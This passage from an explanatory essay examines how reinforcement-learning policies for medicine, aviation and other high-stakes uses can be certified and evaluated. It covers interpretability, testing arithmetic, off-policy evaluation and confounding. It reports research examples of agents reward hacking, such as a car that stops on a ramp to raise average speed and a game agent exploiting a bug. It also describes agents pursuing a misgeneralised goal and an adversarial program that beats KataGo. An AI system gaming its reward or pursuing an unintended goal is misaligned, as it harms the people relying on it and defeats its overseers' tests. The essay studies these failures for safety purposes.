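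London's standard is also demanding, because it requires trials. Very few medical RL policies have been through one, and most would fail his test as clearly as they fail Rudin's. His reply is even weaker outside medicine. Nobody can run a randomised trial on real battles, and a defendant who has a right to contest a decision keeps that right even if the method does well on average.

The argument Ghassemi's group makes against explanations is stronger for RL. A typical explanation lists the chart entries that most influenced a dose, but the policy chooses the dose based on predicted later outcomes. In the invented example of the high and moderate doses, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.2 reversed the choice for the same patient and chart. Explanations of both choices might still list the same three entries. To dispute the dose, a doctor would need to know how far ahead the program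 looks and how it defines success, which the list doesn't include.

Validation, the proposed alternative to explanation, is harder to apply to reinforcement learning than to diagnosis. Researchers can test a diagnostic model on old scans because its conclusion doesn't affect whether the patient had the disease. They cannot test a new series of doses this way because the records contain no outcome for a treatment that nobody gave.

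The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested also becomes harder to produce. To explain a credit score, the operator can change one fact and run the model again. But if a policy set a parolee's reporting conditions every month, a different fact in January would have changed that month's conditions, which might have changed how the parolee behaved in February. To say how the year would have gone, the agency would need a model of the parolee's behavior as well as the policy. Random selection also makes decisions harder to explain. If an algorithm like Adaptive Bin Sampling gives a tax return a 3% chance of selection and the return is selected, the true explanation is partly that the taxpayer was unlucky, which the taxpayer has no way to contest.

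Overriding a series of actions is harder than rejecting one prediction. Article 14 calls for a way to halt a system "in a safe state". A doctor can ignore a model's diagnosis, but abruptly stopping a vasopressor can kill the patient, and a fighter jet cannot halt in the air. Whoever takes over has to continue from the situation the policy has created, so they need some idea of what the policy was about to do.

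Even a readable policy's effects can be hard to predict. Any nurse can follow a one-line rule that adds insulin every hour while glucose is high. But injected insulin keeps working for hours, so the doses accumulate, and glucose may fall dangerously low long after the rule has stopped adding more. To predict how the rule will affect a patient overnight, a person has to understand the patient's body as well as the rule.

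## Why is a learned policy hard to certify?

An authority that approves an ordinary autopilot can inspect how engineers arrived at each part of the software, as well as how the software performs. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires engineers to write down what the software must do, refine this into a design, write the code and test it. They also record links between these stages in both directions. Suppose the autopilot must never command a bank of more than 30 degrees. An inspector can follow the links from this requirement to the lines of code that enforce the limit and the tests that check it. The inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves, which exposes code that doesn't serve any requirement.

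A trained network breaks this chain between the requirement and the tests. Engineers can write the same requirement and run the same tests, but no line of code in the network enforces the limit. The network's behaviour comes from all its weights, the numbers that training sets jointly. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report for Europe's aviation regulator: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

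Tests of a network reveal little about how it will respond to inputs nobody tried. In ordinary code, a tester can see that every angle above 30 degrees takes the same branch, so one or two tests cover them all. A network has no such branches that a person can read, so a correct response at 31 degrees is little evidence of a correct one at 47 degrees in a crosswind. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* adds that repeated tests cannot verify a network because its output varies by design, but this overstates the problem, since a network with fixed weights can respond identically to identical inputs.

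Partial substitutes exist, such as mathematical proof and in-flight monitoring. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which concluded that each of these methods meets only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

### A reward that leaves something out

The chain also depends on correct requirements, and in RL the reward stands in for many of them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a policy to control a simulated car joining a highway. They wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded high average speed. Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge, which raised the average speed but kept that car's passengers from reaching their destination.

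Researchers tried nine flawed rewards in four simulators. Five led to worse results on the true objective, and in four cases the decline came suddenly as the networks grew. A certifier who tested a smaller version would have had no warning of the decline.

Average speed is a reasonable measure as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. A stand-in reward $\tilde{R}$ is a fair proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two are correlated in the situations that some ordinary base policy meets. Hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on the proxy does worse by the true reward than the base policy did:

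$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Past data can therefore support a reward that fails once a policy optimises it.

Medical rewards have similar gaps. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) compares two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives, both trained on records of 47,144 intensive-care stays. One was rewarded only for low pain, the other for low pain and survival to 30 days after discharge. Patients whose doctors had acted more like the pain-only policy died slightly more often (a rank correlation of 0.12), and those whose doctors had acted more like the other policy died less often (−0.32), though these are only associations in past records. The policies differed on patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy favoured opioids and the other favoured propofol, a sedative.

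Rewarding survival does not ensure that a policy's estimated value reflects patient safety. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), a reward based on death alone produced value estimates with almost no relation to whether patients stayed within safe ranges on the ventilator.

Designers usually find such gaps by watching the trained policy and editing the reward by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates the repair by collecting judgements of which of two behaviours is better and correcting the reward where it ranks the two differently. The method needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the experiments generated these judgements from the true reward, which no hospital has, and real reviewers would have to recognise the bad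 behaviour themselves.

### Errors that add up

Even with a good reward, harm can build up over many decisions that are each acceptable, as when a delivery vehicle lingers in hazardous zones. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) therefore labels whole sequences of events as safe or unsafe.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measure how many mistakes in a row a policy can survive. They calculate the expected loss of reward when they replace the policy's next $n$ actions with random ones. The safety margin is the number of random actions the system can take before that loss is likely to exceed a set tolerance. In the video game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. A supervisor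 could use the margins to decide when to pay attention.

The measure probably understates some dangers, though, because random errors partly cancel out, while a stuck blood pressure sensor pushes every dose in the same direction.

### Success in the wrong world

Some of Pan's agents were supposed to fly a plane in the game Riverraid for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. They earned a high reward by finding a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running. More tests in the same simulator would only have confirmed the high reward.

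Even a simulator without bugs can differ from the real world, since a real machine may have to work from camera images instead of exact positions. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of input on eight simulated robot tasks with safety limits. With camera images, agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limits, and on five of the tasks no method learned a useful policy. A certificate based on simulation therefore needs separate evidence that the simulator resembles the real world, including the machine's sensors. For the X-62A, that evidence came partly from test pilots, who noticed in flight that the agent closed on its target too fast.

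### The wrong goal

A policy can also learn a different goal from the one its reward describes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was correct, since the agent scored only for getting the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

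This failure is a problem for certification because "get the coin" and "go right" require the same moves in every training level, so an agent with the wrong goal would pass any test drawn from those levels. The problem is easy to fix, but only if someone thinks to vary the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that moving it around within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

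*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss rare cases. Suppose a mouse must find cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze, and each maze is worth at most 1 point. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may never correct this behaviour. In two of the paper's three tasks, standard training went wrong until this kind of shortcut failed in about 10% of the mazes.

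One alternative is to concentrate training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, this worked when only 1% of mazes were informative, but it still failed in some harder cases. The method also requires a way to generate the informative situations and a reward that is correct in them. Although a maze designer can provide both, a hospital cannot create the patients the agent would need to train on.

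### Opponents who look for weaknesses

An opponent can search for a policy's weakest point, which accidents may never expose. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned mostly by playing itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games, although amateurs beat it easily, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes. Its main tactic was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. One of the researchers learned the tactic and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

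Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won 92% of games with a slight variation.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. Letting the defender search further ahead weakened this attack, but another attacker still won 42% of games against a very deep search.
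- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a different one, which lost to the same kind of trick.

Researchers have since found the weakness in other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies agents trained by self-play in seven environments, including simple forms of poker, against an adversary that blocks some of their moves. Carefully chosen blocks did much more damage than random ones, and further training did not help the agents recover.

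Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore strange positions. If they are right, the finding matters for air combat, where Centaur also trained through self-play. The Go attackers could query the defender's neural network as often as they liked, whereas an enemy air force might need a captured drone or a stolen copy of the network to do so. An attacker on a computer network can probe its defences more easily.

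### Same recipe, different policy

Training involves random choices, starting with the network's initial weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices. *GzDRL* (2026) reports a drone-hovering test in which five training runs with the same seed produced identical policies, while five runs with different seeds produced final scores with a standard deviation of 7%. Results vary more on harder tasks. Tomilin and colleagues found that the uncertainty in a method's average score was about 90% of that average after two runs and 22% after five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% after 20 runs, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

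Safety also varied with the task. No method kept its average safety cost below the limit on all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. The most reliable one did so on 23 but earned little reward. Because the limit applied to an average, even a policy that met it could have exceeded it in individual episodes.

An authority can therefore approve a particular set of weights, but not the training procedure that produced it. Developers who train many versions and submit the best one, as GLUCOSE's developers did, must also test that version on fresh data.

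A system that keeps learning after approval becomes a new policy with each update. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one object in a maze, then retrained most of them to seek another. When they tested the 108 agents with unfamiliar pairs of objects, preferences from the first stage often persisted, and reversing the order of training could change the final preferences. These were small networks in toy mazes, so the effect might be weaker or stronger in other systems. But it suggests that an update can correct the behaviour developers test while leaving in place an older goal that reappears in new conditions.

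### The arithmetic of testing

If nobody can inspect the policy's reasoning, why not simply test it until everyone is satisfied? Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

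$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that means 2,995 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4,740. A large hospital study could run either number of trials. Civil aviation uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats it as well known that operational testing alone cannot demonstrate such reliability.

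Simulation can provide the required hours of testing. Tomilin and colleagues' simulator runs about a million steps per second on one graphics processor for its simpler robots. At ten decisions per second, a thousand such processors would simulate 3 billion hours in less than two days. A realistic aircraft would take much longer to simulate, but the larger problem is that the test would measure how often the policy fails in the simulator rather than in flight.

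The formula also holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a dosing policy treats 2,995 patients without a serious error, and 1% of them, about 30 people, have kidney failure. Thirty cases without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5% in that group. If a second hospital uses the same policy and 30% of its patients have kidney failure, its overall error rate could be nearly 3%, about 30 times the rate that the first hospital's results seemed to rule out.

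Prashant and Easwaran make the same assumption, which they call trivial, when they calculate guarantees from sampled behaviour. It is standard in the mathematics, but it may be the weakest part of the argument in a hospital or a war. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) concludes that uncertainty about the environment makes an absolute guarantee infeasible, and proposes a statistical one instead. An opponent undermines even a statistical guarantee by deliberately creating situations that were rare in testing.

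The trials must also be independent. The 18 dosing decisions in a three-day stay count as one trial rather than 18, because each decision affects the next. When the developer updates the policy, the count of trials starts again unless the developer can show how the new version's failure rate relates to the old one's.

### What is peculiar to reinforcement learning

Most of these difficulties affect all machine learning. An image classifier also lacks a readable link from requirement to code, varies with its random seed, and can fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The statistical limits apply to any system, learned or not. Even the CoinRun failure resembles that of classifiers that recognise cows by the grass behind them.

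RL makes several of them worse because the policy acts. A classifier trained on poor labels makes mistakes on whatever images arrive, while an RL policy with a poor reward may steer towards the very situations in which the reward is wrong, as the stopped car did. Putting a policy into use can itself cause distribution shift, errors can add up over a sequence, and the need to practise makes simulators, with all their gaps, hard to avoid. (Policies trained on hospital records avoid the simulator but inherit the errors in the records.)

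### Nobody certifies doctors this way

Medical boards don't trace doctors' decisions to written requirements, and pilots don't fly 3 billion hours before getting a licence. Human experts also pursue the wrong goals, differ from one another and keep learning after they qualify. If a dosing policy clearly saved more patients than doctors do, it would be unreasonable to reject it for failing to meet a standard that no doctor meets.

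An examiner who licenses a pilot can treat a few hours of good flying as strong evidence about many situations the test did not cover, because the pilot, like the examiner, has a human body, common sense and a wish to survive. The same inference can fail badly for a learned policy, as the Go programs show. A person who played at KataGo's level would not lose to a trick that amateurs can avoid, but KataGo did. People can also explain the trick to a novice in a few sentences, whereas KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many examples.

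A fault in a learned policy can also reach far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, which colleagues may notice because they practise differently. If a thousand hospitals install the same policy, they all get the same fault at once, with no differing colleague to compare it with. Whole professions have also adopted harmful treatments, but human errors seldom spread as fast as a software update.

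The comparison with people is most useful for setting the target. For sepsis, where doctors disagree about the right doses, a sensible test is whether the policy does better than current care in a fair trial, and such a trial needs far fewer than a billion patients. The target is less clear when a learned policy replaces a pilot, because the policy is equipment doing a pilot's job. Aviation applies its one-in-a-billion figure to equipment but licenses pilots by examination and experience.

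## Can a policy be judged from past records before it acts?

Before a hospital uses a dosing policy on patients, even in a trial, it needs some reason to believe that the policy is no worse than its doctors. Researchers usually turn to off-policy evaluation, the method behind the AI Clinician's favourable score. Nobody has observed how patients fare under the new policy, so researchers estimate this from past records. They can give extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have, or predict the missing outcomes one step at a time.

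### Weighting the patients

Call the doctors' policy $\pi_b$ and the new policy $\pi_e$, and let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward over a course of illness $\tau$. The value of the new policy is the average of $R$ over the courses it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by each course's probability under the doctors turns this into an average over the kind of courses that the hospital has on record:

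$$J(\pi_e)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)$$

A patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, so the probabilities of the starting state and of each next state cancel. Only the action probabilities remain:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

The method, called importance sampling, multiplies each recorded patient's total reward by this weight and averages the results. It needs no model of the illness. Tax audits can be weighted in a similar way, with a return of a type the agency seldom selects representing many others. The method works only if doctors sometimes chose each action that the new policy would choose, because otherwise no record can represent that action.

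Suppose a hospital has records of 17,000 patients, each with 18 four-hour steps, and wants to evaluate a policy that gives a fixed dose in each state. A single disagreement between doctor and policy makes one factor zero, so the stay drops out. If doctors match the policy half the time at each step, the chance of a complete match is $0.5^{18}$, or about one in 262,000. The hospital can expect 0.06 complete matches, so it probably has none. At 80% agreement, it can expect about 306.

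If doctors choose the policy's dose with probability $p$ at each step, a stay that matches the policy at all 18 steps has a weight of $p^{-18}$ and every other stay has a weight of zero, so the variance of the weights is $p^{-18}-1$. That is about 55 at 80% agreement and 262,143 at 50%. With 50% agreement, if survival earns 100 points and one survivor matches, the policy's estimated value is about 1,540, even though the maximum is 100. In 94% of such datasets, no stay matches and the estimate is zero. The method is still right on average across datasets, but a hospital with only one dataset can't rely on the estimate.

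The 306 usable patients give only an imprecise estimate of mortality. If a fifth of them died, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 0.6 points for all 17,000 patients. The evaluation could easily miss a policy that cut deaths from 20% to 17%, which would be a major advance.

Most medical studies use a weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the possible range at the price of some bias. It can also hide how little evidence there is, because if only one patient matches, the estimate is simply that patient's outcome. Researchers therefore report an effective sample size:

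$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 306 if all 306 weights are equal, and about 1 if one weight dwarfs the rest. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared many candidate policies on a scale where 100 means everyone survives. Policies with small effective samples scored close to 100, and scores fell as the effective sample grew. Choosing the policy with the highest score therefore tends to select one that almost no patient's actual treatment resembled.

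Real records contain about as little usable data as the example suggests. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a sepsis policy and tested it on 3,855 patients, of whom an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, at 3.7 steps against 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay gives the policy fewer chances to disagree with the doctors. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

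### Predicting one step at a time

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation, which can use a patient's record even when only some of the doctor's decisions match the policy's. Suppose a doctor gave a high dose at noon, as the policy would have, but a low dose at four o'clock, when the policy would have kept the dose high. Importance sampling discards that patient's record, while fitted Q-evaluation keeps the noon step. It adds the reward recorded between noon and four to a prediction of the reward from four o'clock onward under the policy's dose. The prediction comes from other patients who were in a similar state and received that dose.

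At first the predictions are guesses. The procedure calculates a target of this kind for every recorded step, fits a regression to the targets, uses the regression to calculate better targets, and repeats. After enough rounds, information about who survived has spread from the last step back to the first. The final estimate is the average predicted total at the start of a stay. The recursion differs from the one that defines the best possible policy's values only in using the next action that the policy under test would choose, rather than the action with the highest predicted total.

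The estimate now uses every step of every stay, so its variance falls. But it is only as accurate as the regression, which will produce a number even for a dose that no patient in that state ever received.

Judging a policy by the values it learned in training is a bad idea, because training favours whichever actions those values happen to overrate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports that, in about 450 training runs on stroke records, these values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Gottesman's group found a similar problem with a model of sepsis patients fitted to the training records. The model's estimate of the policy's value was about 70, whereas a hospital where nobody died and stays were of average length would score about 50.

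### Reasons that nobody recorded

Both methods assume that the recorded state contains every factor that influenced the doctor's choice and also affects the outcome. Such a factor is called a hidden confounder if it is missing from the record.

In a hypothetical example, 200 patients have identical charts, but half of them look grey and clammy. The doctor can see this but doesn't record it. Whatever the dose, 40% of the grey patients and 10% of the others will die. The doctor gives a high dose to 80 of the 100 grey patients and to 20 of the others. Of the 100 patients on the high dose, 34 die, compared with 16 of the 100 on the low dose. An algorithm given only the charts, doses and outcomes would estimate that the low dose roughly halves mortality, when the dose actually made no difference. Adding a million records of the same kind would shrink the estimate's margin of error without making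 it more accurate.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from sepsis, in which undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis, and so the first antibiotics, while also making death more likely. The paper shows that unrecorded factors like this do much more damage to an evaluation when decisions are made in sequence, because small errors at each decision multiply. If an unrecorded factor makes each action ratio wrong by 10% in the same direction, the weight after 18 steps is wrong by a factor of about 5.6.

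Their remedy is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors can affect each decision, then calculate the policy's worst possible value within that limit. When hidden factors may affect every decision, the range is usually too wide to be useful. It can be informative when hidden factors affect only one decision, such as whether to start antibiotics on arrival, and staff follow a protocol after that. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also gives a range instead of a single estimate, and notes that the fields that must rely on records because experiments are costly or unethical are generally the ones with hidden confounders.

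Some studies use a simpler check, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. They count it in the policy's favour if mortality is lowest where the gap is zero. The AI Clinician's result in its second database was evidence of this sort. Gottesman and colleagues drew the plot for their learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anybody. All three plots showed this favourable pattern, and those for vasopressors were indistinguishable, so the check is weak evidence that a policy is good. The pattern appeared because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, while most of the recommended doses were small, so a small gap mostly meant a mild illness.

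### Severity inside the reward

Confounding can distort an evaluation even when the confounder is recorded. Rhee's stroke study covers 44,894 patients treated in South Korea from 2018 onward, with six drug strategies for preventing clots and two decision points, in the acute phase and at discharge. The reward came mainly from a seven-grade disability scale three months later. Under fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors. With an added penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the lead rose to 0.0101 and was statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

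Rhee then ran the standard test for hidden confounding, as Kalimouttou's group did for vasopressin. To account for the larger lead, an unrecorded factor would have needed a link of roughly 18 to 1 with both treatment and outcome. Despite this apparently strong evidence, the lead could still have reflected the severity of the original stroke, which heavily influences disability at three months. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from facts known before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than the prediction. With the same correction to the penalty for early worsening, the lead fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). When the outcome was disability at one year, the lead fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero.

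This bias came from measured severity, so a test for unmeasured factors could not have found it. In theory the correction should not have changed the lead, because subtracting a forecast made before treatment lowers both policies' scores by the same amount. The lead shrank anyway, which suggests that the regression had not fully separated severity from treatment, although part of the change may have come from each reward producing its own policy. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to about 27% by Rhee's estimate. Even the lead of 0.0101 amounts to only about 6% of one grade on the disability scale, though a p-value of 0.0002 could still have helped to sell the policy to a hospital.

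### Readings from the future

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore group the records into blocks of time, often four hours long, and average the values in each block. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies in their review had resampled their data in this or a similar way.

Suppose the block from noon to four supplies both the state and the action. A doctor raises the vasopressor at one o'clock, and the patient's blood pressure recovers by two. The average blood pressure for the block includes the recovery, so the policy learns to choose a dose from readings that the dose produced. A policy choosing a dose at the bedside at noon would not have those readings. The evaluation won't expose the problem if it uses the same blocks.

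The correction is to shift the actions by one step, so that each block's state is paired with the next block's treatment. Sun and Tang define their problem this way, following earlier work by Tang and colleagues. A policy trained on shifted data uses only information a doctor would have had at the time.

Frost and colleagues also use the shifted alignment, and found that it causes a different error. They examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and identified when staff changed the insulin in response to a high or low glucose reading. The typical response took 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one, so the reading and the response usually fell in the same block. After the shift, the response appears to follow from the previous block's glucose, which may have been normal, and the high reading appears to come after the extra insulin, so an algorithm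 could learn that insulin raises glucose. Blocks reversed the order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider blocks reversed more of them.

To measure the effect of resampling, the team ran a trial on 30 simulated people with type 1 diabetes. A trained program acted as a competent but imperfect clinician, making decisions at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. The team then trained three offline algorithms on the program's records, either with the original timing or resampled into time blocks, and tested them on simulated patients not used in training. With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded decisions did better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than when trained on the original data, by up to 60%.

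Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal this. It was fairly accurate on data with the original timing, but on data in blocks it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The policies had learned to exploit patterns that existed only in the blocks, and because the evaluation used the same blocks, its predictions included those false gains. A hospital that relied on it could have approved a trial of a policy that performed worse than its own staff.

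The size of the effect in a real hospital is uncertain because the simulated clinician acted at random times, while real staff act sooner when a patient is getting worse, and the simulated patients had far fewer measurements than real ones. But the reversed glucose readings came from real records, so the simulator did not create the distortion.

### Shorter steps or natural ones

Dividing the records into shorter steps is the obvious remedy, but fewer records then match the policy throughout. Three days contain 72 one-hour steps, so to keep 306 complete matches out of 17,000, the policy would have to agree with the recorded treatment about 95% of the time at each step. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. When they tested candidate policies on about 2,750 of these stays, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour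 steps but no more than 80 with one-hour steps.

Policies trained on one-hour or two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, though only with one of the two methods that Sun and Tang used to model the doctors' behaviour. On one-hour test data, the two-hour policy scored 96.3, against 94.1 for the doctors, which would mean about two more survivors per hundred patients. Its effective sample was 47 patients, which would include about three deaths at the doctors' death rate, so the comparison depends on very few people.

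Frost and colleagues recommend dropping the blocks and keeping the natural intervals between decisions. The algorithm then discounts future rewards by the time that passed, so a dose that ran for two hours counts as one decision lasting two hours. In their simulation, this approach gave the best policies and the most accurate evaluations. It may be harder to apply to real charts, which show when a nurse changed a dose but often not when a doctor considered a change and decided against it.

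### A policy that mostly defers

PROP-RL, a procedure for building and testing offline policies, takes the opposite approach to the shortage of matches by keeping the policy close to what doctors already do. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied it to the daily decision of whether to give a drug that removes excess fluid to hospital patients who need oxygen. They had records of 36,570 stays and set aside the most recent year, with 6,805 stays, for the final test.

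The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the earlier records into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Group similar patient-days into states, and treat the grouping itself as something to test.
3. Estimate how often doctors give the drug in each state.
4. Train policies that avoid rare actions and poorly understood states, and choose the settings that do well across all ten splits.
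5. Evaluate the final policy once, on the year set aside.

The second step addresses an instability that Gottesman's group had found. When they repeated their grouping of sepsis patients from a different random start, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment only 26% of the time.

PROP-RL also defers to doctors in states where the choice seems to make little difference. The diuretic policy deferred in 36 of its 60 states, followed the majority of doctors in 22, and went against the majority in 2. As a result, its effective sample was 3,168 of the 6,805 test stays. When Lee and colleagues removed the deference, every candidate policy had an effective sample below 10%, and they could not evaluate any policy reliably.

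The estimated death rate was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under the doctors, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through the two disputed states, the estimates were 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under the doctors, which would be a remarkable gain from one common drug. The policy always gives the drug in those states, while doctors gave it about a third of the time, perhaps because the patients were older and had mild kidney trouble. If doctors reserved the drug for patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, it would seem to save lives even if it had no effect. Lee and colleagues chose the recorded features with a clinician's help to limit this problem, but accept that some of it may remain.

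Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that would catch several of the failures above: confirm the result with fitted Q-evaluation, require an effective sample of at least 10%, test for hidden confounders, remove predictable severity from the reward, repeat the comparison with a method other than RL, and check whether the result holds in subgroups. The stroke study fails its own second step, with an effective sample of 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Rhee also notes that the AI Clinician paper does not report fitted Q-evaluation. This is a little harsh, because the method appeared a year after that paper. Nobody has yet tested the checklist on other data.

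*EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment with simulated patients, argues that simulation and off-policy estimates are each insufficient alone but more convincing when they agree. That is true if their errors are independent. But a simulator trained on the same charts used for the off-policy estimates will share the charts' hidden confounders, and may share their time blocks.

### What records can settle before a trial

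Past records are more useful for ruling a policy out than for approving it. If hardly any patients received the treatment a policy recommends, its score is meaningless, which the effective sample size will usually show. Researchers can also run the evaluation on a policy they know to be bad, as Jeter's group did with the policy of giving neither drug. No treatment also ranked first in one of Gottesman's tests. An evaluation that scores such a policy above the doctors' decisions cannot support any other policy either.

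Past records can also show where to look for improvements. States in which similar patients get different treatment, like the two in the diuretic study, are good candidates for a trial because doctors are already divided. Gottesman and colleagues suggest using AI to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments", and advise against looking for brilliant treatments that nobody has tried.

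No statistical test can prove that the records include every confounder, so people who know how the ward works have to judge whether they do. The records also cannot show how doctors will respond to a policy's advice, because none of the doctors in them received any. Lee and colleagues treat their own result only as a way to decide which policies deserve a prospective study.

Past records allow a more reliable judgment when the original decisions were made partly at random, with known probabilities. A tax agency that selects audits at random, using probabilities it set itself, knows $\pi_b$ exactly, and no unrecorded hunch can have influenced the selection. Hospitals could also choose at random between two doses they consider equally acceptable, but they would then already be running a trial.

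## Can the policy itself be made readable, and at what cost?

Past records leave much about a policy uncertain, so a hospital might want someone to read the policy itself and look for mistakes before a trial. Because nobody can read a neural network that way, researchers have built policies in forms that people can follow, most often decision trees. Each step in a tree is a yes-or-no question about the state, such as whether blood pressure is below 65, and the answer leads either to another question or to a *leaf*, which gives the action.

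*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) presents a small decision tree for a game in which a tiger chases an antelope around a five-by-five grid. The two animals can be in 625 combinations of positions. The tree applies three tests before each move and has eight leaves, so eight rules cover every combination.

A policy can also be a short program, with loops and sequences of steps as well as conditions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists state machines, which switch between simple behaviours when set conditions are met, and formulas. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a formula for Mountain Car, a game in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. It calculates a score for each action from the car's position $p$ and velocity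 $v$, and the car takes the action with the highest score:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{left} &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\ \text{coast} &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\ \text{right} &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054\end{aligned}$$

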